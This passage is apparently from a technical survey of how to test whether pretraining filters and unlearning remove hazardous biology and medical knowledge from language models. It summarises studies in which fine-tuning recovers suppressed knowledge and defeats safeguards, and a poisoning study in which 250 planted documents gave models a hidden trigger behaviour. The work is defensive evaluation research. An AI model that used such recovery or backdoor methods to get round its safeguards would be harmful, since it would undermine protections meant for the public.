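With a weight of 100, the adjustment can improve predictions in the forget domain only if it does almost no harm elsewhere. Because each token gets the same adjustment in every context, the procedure can make "virus" more likely overall, but not specifically in the sentences where it belongs. Any loss that remains after calibration is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than the uncalibrated loss. The team calibrated every model this way, including filtered models that had never trained on the forget domain. To make models of different sizes easier to compare,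 they also converted losses into equivalent amounts of Spanish text. They did not calibrate the models for this conversion, so word avoidance may have affected those estimates.

The average loss also doesn't show how the damage is spread across tokens. If one token in a hundred goes from a loss of 2 to a loss of 52, the average rises by 0.5, the same as if the loss of every token rose by 0.5. A few extreme losses would suggest that the model had lost a few words, while a small rise across all tokens would suggest that it had got worse at the subject generally. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the loss of individual tokens in biology articles after calibration. With their own masking method, many tokens had moderately higher losses than in the filtered and unfiltered models, without a surge of extreme values. This check takes very little work, since the tester has already calculated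 the loss for each token.

### Style, vocabulary and later training

Even after calibration, text loss depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts, and a model can use medical words while getting the facts wrong. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

A tester can isolate a fact by comparing a model's loss on a true sentence with its loss on a false version that differs by one term. For example, the true sentence could say that sand flies spread the disease leishmaniasis, and the false one could replace "sand flies" with "mosquitoes". The style is identical, so it can't explain a difference in loss. "Mosquitoes" is a more common word, which could favour the false version, but that matters less if the tester looks at how filtering changes the gap between the two losses. An average over several hundred facts would measure knowledge more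 directly than the loss on whole articles, though it takes more work to prepare.

Text loss also misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set the kind of limit Pachocki proposed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI data in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

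This isn't a serious problem when comparing two small models straight after pretraining, since neither has had the later training. It matters more when a developer wants to draw conclusions about a finished product. Reinforcement learning might help a large model make better use of whatever hazardous knowledge a filter missed, and a loss measured beforehand wouldn't reveal this. Shilov and colleagues, whose results rely entirely on loss, similarly acknowledge that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks or prove that a dangerous capability is gone.

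Text loss is still the most practical measure for very small models. If a filter doesn't raise the loss on forget-domain text, it has probably missed most of that text, or the baseline had learned almost nothing from it. If the loss rises, the filter changed what the model learned, but the tester needs one of the other measures to find out whether the change affected its knowledge of facts.

### Looking inside the model

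Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal processing. At every layer, a language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in one of these lists to predict something about the token, such as whether it is medical. Researchers train only the probe's weights, not the model's. If the probe succeeds, the information it needed was present in the model's representation of the text.

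Rathi and Radford trained probes on about 2 million tokens to separate medical from non-medical text. The filtered models had been trained on little medical text, or had received it as input without being trained to predict it, and the largest of them scored around chance on medical exams. The probes still worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. Token filtering made the probes somewhat worse on small models, but the gap shrank as the models got larger.

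On the harder task of distinguishing neurology text from infectious-disease text, however, probes trained on the filtered models did noticeably worse than those trained on the baseline. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would be enough to recognise medicine as a whole, because all of it is unfamiliar, but not to tell one branch from another.

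Recognising a subject is therefore very different from knowing it, so a successful medical probe doesn't show that the filter failed. Recognition can even be useful. When the team trained their chat models to refuse health questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often.

Probes that test finer distinctions between subjects could help with the floor effect, since they don't require the model to answer questions. If a small unfiltered model can separate neurology from infectious disease and its filtered counterpart can't, the filter has removed something more specific than general familiarity with medicine. But the distinction may still rest on vocabulary. A probe trained on millions of labelled tokens can also learn which words belong to which subject with little help from the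 model. Training the same probe on a model with random parameters shows how much of its accuracy comes from learning these word associations.

Even a probe that beats this control shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it to answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on what deep ignorance looks like inside a network, as opposed to knowledge that a safeguard has suppressed.

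## Testing how quickly the knowledge comes back

A recovery test can help separate missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge without looking inside the model. The tester fine-tunes the model on text about the removed subject and measures how much training brings the knowledge back. A little training should be enough if the model still has the knowledge, while a model that never had it has to learn the subject from the new text, which takes longer. Two models with the same exam score can therefore recover at very different speeds.

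To see what fast recovery looks like, researchers compare filtered models with models that have been through unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. A common method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. RMU trains the model to move its internal representations of forget-domain text towards a random direction while keeping its representations of other text much the same. Rathi and Radford consider RMU's combination of effectiveness and robustness the best available, or close to it.

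Even so, much of the knowledge survives. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and one other unlearning method in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that fine-tuning on unrelated data restored almost all of the models' earlier performance. The models could hardly have learned the answers from that data, so they must have retained them after unlearning.

### Recovery in three filtering experiments

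O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same collection of scientific papers about weapons-related biology and tracked its scores. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, with the parameters adjusted once per step after processing a batch of text. They fine-tuned each model four times, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice adjusting only a small added set. The filtered models resisted the training for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, especially since some of the WMDP-Bio questions come from papers in that collection.

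For comparison, the harmless Wikipedia fine-tuning used the same settings as the fine-tuning on biology papers, and it revived only the circuit-broken models' biology scores. If harmless text raises a score, the model probably had the knowledge already, but if only the biology papers raise it, the model may be learning the material for the first time.

O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies, none of which fine-tuned for more than 3,000 steps. Still, they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain.

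O'Brien and colleagues also ran a recovery test on 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. If so, a toxicity filter is a poor stand-in for a biology filter in these tests.

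Shilov and colleagues instead measured recovery by counting the fine-tuning steps each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on biology text. They fine-tuned their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text.

| Method | Steps to match the baseline | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
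| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original Wikipedia text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models needed roughly two thirds of that to catch up, so they seem to have learned most of the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed about a tenth. The difference between the two filters is too small to rank them, because the step counts are all multiples of 25 and the difference may be no more than one interval between measurements.

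A test like this adds little compute to an experiment. Pretraining took 9,689 steps with batches of about the same size, so even the longest recovery run used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. Trying several training settings multiplies the compute needed for the test, but it remains small.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each model matched the unfiltered baseline's text loss. For each model, they searched for the settings that reached this target fastest, so that a badly chosen setting wouldn't make a model look robust. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with token masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many.

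In the recovery test, the RMU model's text loss on medicine fell steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. Its loss had started at 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. This was close to the loss of about 11.5 for a model that gives every token in its vocabulary of about 100,000 the same probability. Judged by starting loss alone, the RMU model would have seemed to know almost nothing about medicine, and RMU would have looked like the most thorough of the four methods.

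The gap between RMU and document filtering was about sevenfold in the Wikipedia experiment but only 1.5-fold here. Differences in model size, subject and training settings could explain this. Another possible reason is that many of the documents Rathi and Radford's document filter kept still contained some medical text, so a model trained on them would already know some medicine and have less to relearn. A tester can't assume that a ratio from one experiment will hold for another filter.

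### How the floor effect returns

The unfiltered baselines in these experiments had clearly learned the subject. If a small baseline hasn't learned it, a recovery test has the same floor effect as the original exam.

Suppose the baseline scores 26% on a four-option test and the filtered model scores 25%. The filtered model only has to gain one point to "recover", which could happen after a few fine-tuning steps or by luck. If it scores 27% before any fine-tuning, it has already passed the target and the number of steps to recovery is undefined. A tester would also expect a recovery time near zero from a model that retained the knowledge without showing it in its answers. The tester could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter had failed, when neither model had the knowledge to begin with.

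A higher target, such as 40%, requires both models to improve. But if both are learning the subject for the first time, they will take about equally long to reach it, and the result would be the same even if the filter had never been switched on.

Small models may well reach the higher target, because facts that were too rare to learn in pretraining can make up a large share of the fine-tuning text. A small model may therefore end up far above the baseline's original score without recovering anything.

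A recovery test can still help expose a false floor. If the baseline learned something that the exam failed to detect, it should have a head start in fine-tuning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found such a head start in speech models that had trained on one language and then switched to another. Models that had once trained on German relearned it faster than models whose earlier language was English. The advantage over models with no exposure to German shrank most when the researchers swapped the layers that process the earliest stages of speech.

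A tester could fine-tune the unfiltered and filtered models in the same way. If both start at chance but the unfiltered model improves faster, it had probably learned something that the filter kept out of the other model. That could be facts, or just the subject's vocabulary, which would also make new text easier to learn from.

### Making the comparison fair

The most important control is to fine-tune the baseline in the same way, because fine-tuning can raise any model's score. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered and unfiltered models extra multiple-choice practice, both models' WMDP-Bio scores rose slightly, by about the same amount. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, the filtered model's gain could have looked like the beginning of a recovery.

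The models should also have similar general ability, since a weaker model may learn any subject more slowly. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, selective gradient masking left the model slightly worse at general topics than filtering did, which could have explained its slow recovery. To check, they repeated the fine-tuning on copies of the filtered models saved before the end of training, at steps 8,000 and 8,500, when their loss on general topics was close to the masked model's.

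The masked model still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. It also kept a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered model for roughly the first 100 steps, so general weakness doesn't explain its resistance. But its biology loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues suggest that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially. A tester who counted only the steps to the target would have missed this, so testers should plot the whole recovery curve.

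The models also all need the same fine-tuning text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested unlearned models on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, and found that the form of the text mattered more than its topic. In one case, text on the same topic brought back nothing after many steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few steps. If a tester used papers for one model and exam questions for another, the difference in recovery could come from the texts.

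Slow recovery doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned to generate sequences by a hierarchy of rules, then stopped using some of those rules during fine-tuning. The networks took longer to relearn the rules after longer fine-tuning, and this slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the relevant information almost perfectly. At the lowest level of the hierarchy, a fine-tuned network took longer to relearn a rule than a network with random parameters took to learn it, because the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression.

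O'Brien and colleagues may have seen a milder case of earlier training slowing later learning. The filtered models that they trained on false documents about dangerous biology seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly in fine-tuning, at least on multiple-choice tests. A tester who looked only at recovery speed would have thought these models knew less, even though the false documents had often raised their scores before the recovery test began.

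It is useful to compare the filtered model with a reference model that has never trained on the subject. Such a model is easier to guarantee with planted facts, which the tester can leave out of the training data, than with real hazardous knowledge, where it is hard to be sure that every relevant document is missing. If the filtered model learns the facts at about the same speed as the reference model, it probably lacks them. If it learns faster, it may already have learned some of them, and if it learns more slowly, something is interfering with learning.

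### Training on some facts and testing on others

In an ordinary recovery test, the fine-tuning text can contain the answers to the test. The tester then has to judge from the speed of recovery alone whether the knowledge was still in the model or was learned from the text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to "the lack of a reliable baseline" for this judgement. For example, if a model regains its score after 200 steps, it is hard to tell whether that is fast enough to show that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

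They avoid the problem by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others:

1. The tester collects independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help a model guess the rest. One of their sets contains the years of major events in the twentieth century.
2. The developer tries to remove all of these facts from the model.
3. The tester fine-tunes the model on a randomly chosen four fifths of the facts.
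4. The tester asks about the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning can undo a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, but it can't teach the model the facts in the test. If the model answers the test questions correctly, those facts must have been stored in it before the fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. Each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. They measured

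recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when the unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. The methods had hidden most of these facts instead of removing them.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it can make recovery look more complete than it is. Suppose the original model scores 70% after fine-tuning. An unlearned model that guesses on four-option questions would score about 25% and so have a recovery rate of 36%, even though it has recovered nothing. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 61.6%, or 81% of the original model's margin above chance. Correcting for guessing makes little difference to Deeb and Roger's conclusion, but it would matter a lot for a small model scoring near chance.

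They also checked whether the fine-tuning was teaching the answers. They invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned a model that had never trained on any of them. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%. With so few test questions, picking the best of several settings could account for much of the excess over 25%.

As a check in the other direction, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then suppressed the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the knowledge remained in the first. Accuracy fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The method can therefore find hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

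More recently, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a separate decoder, without fine-tuning the model itself, to turn the internal representations at each layer into text. It tested the decoder on forget-domain items held out from the decoder's training data. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including WMDP, the decoder could still recover much of the supposedly forgotten information.

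*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses another way of reading a model's internal state and reaches a different result for RMU. After RMU, the readings for the removed facts fell to the level of facts the model had never known. The paper therefore classes RMU as erasure, by which it means that no prompt can bring the knowledge back, but it accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. A recovery test can thus find knowledge that a reading taken before fine-tuning misses.

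Deeb and Roger tested unlearning, but their method would also work for filtering. A tester could fine-tune the unfiltered and filtered models on some of the facts and test both on the rest. If the unfiltered model rises well above chance and the filtered model doesn't, the unfiltered model had learned facts that the filtered model lacks. If both stay at chance, the unfiltered model probably never learned those facts. Planted facts would work well because the tester can make them independent of one another.

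The main drawback is low precision, because most of the questions go into the fine-tuning set. With 157 test questions, the tester could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more between two models scoring near chance. Repeating the procedure five times, testing on a different fifth of the facts each time, would reduce this to about 6 points. The method also can't test skills such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others, and this is a serious limitation when the hazard is a laboratory procedure.

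### What each result means

The table applies only if the filtered model scores low before fine-tuning and the tester has fine-tuned all the models the same way. A "reference model" is one that has never trained on the subject but is otherwise similar.

| Baseline before fine-tuning | Result of the recovery test | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the floor | The filtered model recovers after a little training, or after training on harmless text | It probably had much of the knowledge, and the first test failed to detect it |
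| Well above the floor | The filtered model recovers faster than the reference model, but not at once | The filter probably missed some of the text, or related subjects gave the model a head start |
| Well above the floor | The filtered model recovers about as slowly as the reference model | The filter probably kept out most of the knowledge at this model size |
| Well above the floor | The filtered model recovers more slowly than the reference model | Something is interfering with learning, so speed is poor evidence of what the model knows |
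| At the floor | The filtered model matches the baseline's original score almost at once | None, because the target was too low |
| At the floor | Both models reach a higher target at the same speed | Either neither model knew the subject or the filter made no difference |
| At the floor | The baseline reaches a higher target first | The baseline had probably learned something that the filter kept out, though it may only be vocabulary |

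### What a slow recovery can't rule out

A failed attempt to recover knowledge shows only that one method didn't work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that tests like theirs give a lower bound on what someone could get out of a model, and they think other methods would probably work better on their own filtered models.

Training settings alone can greatly affect how much accuracy fine-tuning recovers. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After a wider search over settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Their own method could also fail if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, because training it to reveal some facts might not recover the others.

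Recovery tests also measure only what a model has stored in its parameters. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did this with the abstracts in the open-book exam. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness.

This matters most for models that can search the web or a database. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model may add little. They also found that filtered models resisted answering with the abstract in the prompt only if they had also undergone circuit breaking. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book exam.

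A developer planning to release a model with a search tool therefore needs an open-book test as well as a recovery test. Small models are poorly suited to the open-book test because they may be unable to use the abstract, while a larger model trained on the same filtered text could read it and answer correctly.

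## Reading the trend across model sizes

A recovery test compares models of one size, but a developer wants to know what a filter will do in a much larger model. The developer can train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and measure how the filter's effect changes with size. Testers usually track the trend in text loss, because it still varies between models that score at chance on an exam.

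1. **Choose the sizes.** The tester picks four or more, and trains each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, so researchers call it compute-optimal.
2. **Train the pairs.** At each size, one model trains on the full text and one on the filtered text.
3. **Measure the loss.** The tester uses held-out documents from both the forget domain and the retain domain.
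4. **Fit the curves.** On logarithmic axes, loss plotted against training compute usually falls close to a straight line, which means that it follows a power law.
5. **Extrapolate.** The tester extends the lines to the size of the model the developer plans to train.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters therefore needs about 120 × N² operations, and doubling the size quadruples the compute.

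### Compute slowdown

A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into compute:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same forget-domain loss.

A slowdown of 1 means that the filter made no difference. A slowdown of 100 means that the filtered model is only as good at the subject as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. (The appendix by Rathi and Radford gives the formula the other way up, but their headline figures follow this definition.)

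Suppose the unfiltered models' loss on the forget domain follows

loss = 3.0 × (C / 10^18)^(−0.05),

where C is the number of training operations. A filtered model trained with 10^20 operations reaches a loss of 2.9. Setting the formula equal to 2.9 and solving for C gives 10^18 × (3.0/2.9)^20, or about 2 × 10^18 operations. The slowdown is about 50. If the filtered model's loss were 3.0 instead, the matching baseline would need 10^18 operations and the slowdown would be 100.

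A difference of 0.1 in loss has doubled the estimated slowdown. Solving for compute turns the exponent of 0.05 into a power of 20, so a 1% error in the filtered model's loss changes the slowdown by about 22%. Two training runs that differ only in their seed could easily differ in loss by enough to matter. A tester should therefore report the slowdown as a range and publish the raw losses with it.

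### Filtering medicine at six sizes

Rathi and Radford applied this procedure to medicine, using models of six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size, and token filtering beat document filtering at every size.

The 30-fold figure is well supported. Compute grows with the square of model size, so the matching baseline would have about 330 million parameters, which is between the sizes of two trained baselines.

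The 7,000-fold figure lies outside the measured range. Compute-optimal training at 1.8 billion parameters takes only about 900 times as much compute as at 61 million, the size of the smallest baseline. A model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would have about 22 million parameters. The paper describes reading the matching compute off a line drawn through the baselines' losses, but for this figure the line has to be extended below the smallest baseline.

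Extending the line to smaller models is risky because very small models are built differently. The dimensions in the paper imply that the table that turns tokens into numbers holds almost three quarters of the parameters in the 61-million-parameter model, compared with about a ninth in the largest model. A still smaller model would consist mostly of this table, so its loss may not lie on the same line.

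Part of a filtered model's extra loss may also come from giving medical words too little probability in every context, and converting loss to slowdown would magnify that part. In the invented example, a filtered model with a loss of 3.5 has a slowdown of about 2,200. If 0.3 of that loss came from underpredicting medical words, removing it would cut the slowdown to about 360.

If the matching baseline is smaller than any trained in the study, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model must predict medical text worse than an unfiltered model a thirtieth of its size. A cautious reader can take the slowdown to be at least 900-fold and treat 7,000-fold as a rough estimate.

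The same problem affects the low end of the trend. When a filter works, the 61-million-parameter filtered model can only match a baseline smaller than 61 million, which is below the measured range, so its slowdown is always an extrapolation. At 521 million parameters, any slowdown above about 73 is also an extrapolation. Testers should add smaller baselines until the filtered models' losses all fall between measured points. A 22-million-parameter baseline takes one seven-thousandth as much compute to train as the largest model.

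The direction of the trend doesn't depend on this extrapolation. In the raw curves, medical loss falls more slowly with compute in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widens.

### Imperfect labels and aggressive filters

The rising trend came from a fairly accurate filter. To see how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels raises that to about 19%. Small increases in error greatly reduced the slowdown at first, but further errors mattered less once the labels were poor.

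A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the score threshold for removing a token. This removes nearly all of the forget domain, along with a good deal of harmless text. In the experiments, removing harmless text hurt larger models less than smaller ones, so aggressive filtering gave a better balance between the two domains as model size increased, although it still raised the loss on text outside the forget domain.

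Random flips are less harmful than the errors a real filter makes because they remove about the same share of every medical topic. A real classifier might catch almost every journal article but miss most lecture transcripts, leaving a fact that appears mainly in transcripts almost untouched. The average slowdown could then be very large while the slowdown for that fact was close to 1.

### Leakage

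Shilov and colleagues made a similar conversion for their Wikipedia models. They trained unfiltered models at four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the losses. They report a compute penalty, the share of the baseline's compute that an unfiltered model could give up and still match the treated model. A penalty of 95% is a slowdown of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times. The table gives their penalties, with the equivalent slowdowns in brackets.

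| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% (20) | 7% (1.1) | −10% (0.9) |
| Strict filter | 96% (25) | 67% (3) | −15% (0.9) |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% (100) | 38% (1.6) | 5% (1.05) |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models spent the same compute on more general text. The biology percentages are nearly equal, but they correspond to slowdowns that differ by a factor of five. A penalty rounded to 99% could mean a slowdown anywhere from 67-fold to 200-fold. The baselines span only about a 56-fold range of compute, which covers the slowdowns for the two filters but not the one for masking.

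They ran this comparison at only one size, so it can't show a trend. For that they turned to selective gradient masking in the bilingual models. They measured

leakage = forget-domain tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss / forget-domain tokens that the labels missed.

The numerator of the leakage ratio comes from the loss curve of the ordinary models trained on increasing amounts of Spanish. In the run where the labels missed 144 million tokens, the numerator was 965,000 tokens, which gives a leakage of 0.7%.

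Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish. This is encouraging for masking, but the experiment also changed the share of hidden units reserved in each layer. Every model reserved 64 per layer, which was an eighth of the total in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest.

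The result doesn't apply to filtering. A filtered model trains normally on whatever the filter misses, so its leakage is 1 at every size by definition. Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite trend for filtering, with larger models needing more accurate classifiers.

### Learning from a few missed documents

Their reason comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

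The team tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination with three seeds, for 72 models in all. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack was about equally effective when the team halved or doubled the clean text for the two smaller sizes.

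If hazardous documents work the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of them becomes less adequate as training sets grow. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built missed about 2% of the relevant documents in its test set. At that rate, it would let through 2,000 of 100,000 hazardous documents. In a training set 20 times larger, with the same proportion of hazardous documents, it would let through 40,000. To keep the number at 2,000, it could miss only 0.1%.

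The comparison is limited because all 250 poisoned documents taught one simple association with a phrase that appeared nowhere else, while the documents a filter misses might contain thousands of different facts, most mentioned only a few times. Souly and colleagues measured a triggered behaviour, and nobody has shown that a model learns a laboratory technique from the same number of documents.

In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found that models memorised inserted text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger training set, whereas diluting the poisoned text with extra clean text made little difference to the poisoning attack. The tasks differ enough to explain this, because recalling a passage or a personal detail requires far more specific information than producing gibberish in response to a trigger.

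The results are easier to reconcile when the training set grows with the model. The threshold frequency that Gu and colleagues measured falls as model size to the power 1.152, while compute-optimal training text grows in direct proportion to size. The number of times a fact must appear is the product of the two, so it scales as size to the power −0.152. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, that number would fall by about 37%, or by 58% with the exponent that Gu and colleagues' theory predicts. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so they could easily have missed such a drop.

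Biographies and backdoors are very different things to learn, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But both results suggest that the number of examples a model needs stays about the same or falls as models and training sets grow together. A filter with a fixed error rate lets through more of these examples as the training set grows.

### Quality filters at larger scale

Recent work on a different kind of filter gives another reason to doubt extrapolation from small models. Developers commonly filter web text for quality, removing spam, repetition and badly written pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five such filters with no filter at all, using models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, all the training text came from a random sample of about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, a large archive of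 web pages. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of the sample.

Filtering helped when the model was small or had little training. But from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, and this happened earlier in training for larger models. A developer who tested only the 15-million-parameter model, or who stopped training larger models too soon, would have concluded that filtering was better.

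Unfiltered text is better than filtered text only with a great deal of compute. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240 trillion tokens in their source, training on unfiltered text would beat training on text passed through one standard filter at about 10^30 operations. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26.

The team also added documents with shuffled words. These hurt the smallest model, but after enough training a 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without, except when the shuffled text was eight times as long as the original sample. The team suggests that a large model can learn from words appearing together, since a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, for example, still contains both "France" and "Paris".

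These results don't show that a filter against hazardous knowledge stops working. The losses are calculated on general and educational text, so they measure whether a filter makes a model more useful. A quality filter also discards at least half of the web text across every subject, while a hazard filter tries to remove nearly everything about one subject. If it succeeds, the model has too little text left on that subject to make up for what was removed.

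The experiments are still relevant to hazardous knowledge in two ways. A developer with a lot of compute would benefit more from the text a filter discards, so it loses more by filtering aggressively. And if large models can learn from scrambled pages, they may also learn from the fragments of a subject that a filter leaves behind, such as a page that names a material and its source but gives no instructions. Mohri and colleagues didn't test this second possibility.

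### Does filtering get stronger or weaker?

In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed it as unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. The relevant studies measured different things:

| Study | Model sizes | Measurement | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | Compute slowdown on medical text | Rises |
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | Fine-tuning needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining compute | Falls |
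| Maiwald and colleagues | 8M to 3B (protein models) | Damage from filtering to predictions about viral proteins | Rises |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8M to 64M | Leakage under selective gradient masking | Falls |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | Poisoned documents needed for a triggered behaviour | Stays about the same |
| Wei and colleagues | 1B and 8B | Copies needed to memorise inserted text | Falls |

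Most of the apparent conflict comes from confusing a filtered model's lag behind its baseline with the amount of hazardous knowledge it contains. Compute slowdown measures the lag, which can grow even while the filtered model gains hazardous knowledge.

Suppose the unfiltered models' loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 and the filtered models' loss falls as compute to the power −0.02. The compute of the matching baseline then grows as the filtered model's compute to the power 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If the developer trains the filtered model with 100 times as much compute, it matches a baseline trained with about six times as much compute as before, so it has more hazardous knowledge. The slowdown also becomes about 16 times larger, which makes the filter seem to work much better. The filtered model's knowledge would stay fixed only if the slowdown rose as fast as compute.

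This makes even a 7,000-fold slowdown less reassuring. If a developer filtered biology from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and achieved the same slowdown, the model would match an unfiltered one trained with about 7 × 10^22. O'Brien and colleagues used less than half that much compute for the baseline that passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The slowdown might well be larger at 5 × 10^26 operations if the trend continued, but nobody has measured it.

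The floor effect also contributes to the rising trend. A small baseline model has learned little about the subject, so filtering can't lower performance much. As the baseline improves, the possible gap between it and the filtered model widens, even if the filter is no better at finding hazardous text. Among the protein models, for example, only the two largest had learned enough about viruses for filtering to lower performance significantly.

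The lag is the right measure for comparing filtering with doing nothing, and the evidence from medicine suggests that filtering becomes more worthwhile as models grow. But when a developer is deciding whether a model is safe to release, the model's hazardous knowledge matters more than the lag. The work on missed documents and rare facts gives good reason to expect a large model to learn things that a small one trained on the same filtered text did not.

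The two sides would actually disagree if the slowdown began to fall at some model size. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, which they call U-shaped scaling. A sufficiently capable model might work out a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Their own trend is a smooth curve through six points that stops at 1.8 billion, so it gives little information about whether the slowdown would begin to fall in larger models.

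Planting invented facts in the training data could help settle the question. A tester could insert them at known frequencies, imitate filters that miss 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the copies, and train models of several sizes on each version. Plotting accuracy on the facts alongside the slowdown would show how far the filtered models lag and when they begin to learn from the copies the filter missed. At 20 tokens per parameter and $4 per chip-hour, one training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $16,000, and the smaller models would add little to the total.

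## Letting an automated loop choose the filter

A developer can usually vary a filter in many ways, such as lengthening the keyword list, changing the classifier's threshold, or adding a second classifier to review what the first one flags. In an automated loop, a program or AI agent can search through these options by proposing a filter, training a small model on the filtered text, and using the scores to propose the next filter. The loop only needs to rank the filters correctly, which should be easier than predicting how much a large model will know after filtering.

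Nobody appears to have published a loop that tunes a filter for hazardous knowledge. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applies word lists of increasing strictness to CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, and reports how much text each list removes. But its loop attacks a model and strengthens the safeguards, and doesn't adjust the filter.

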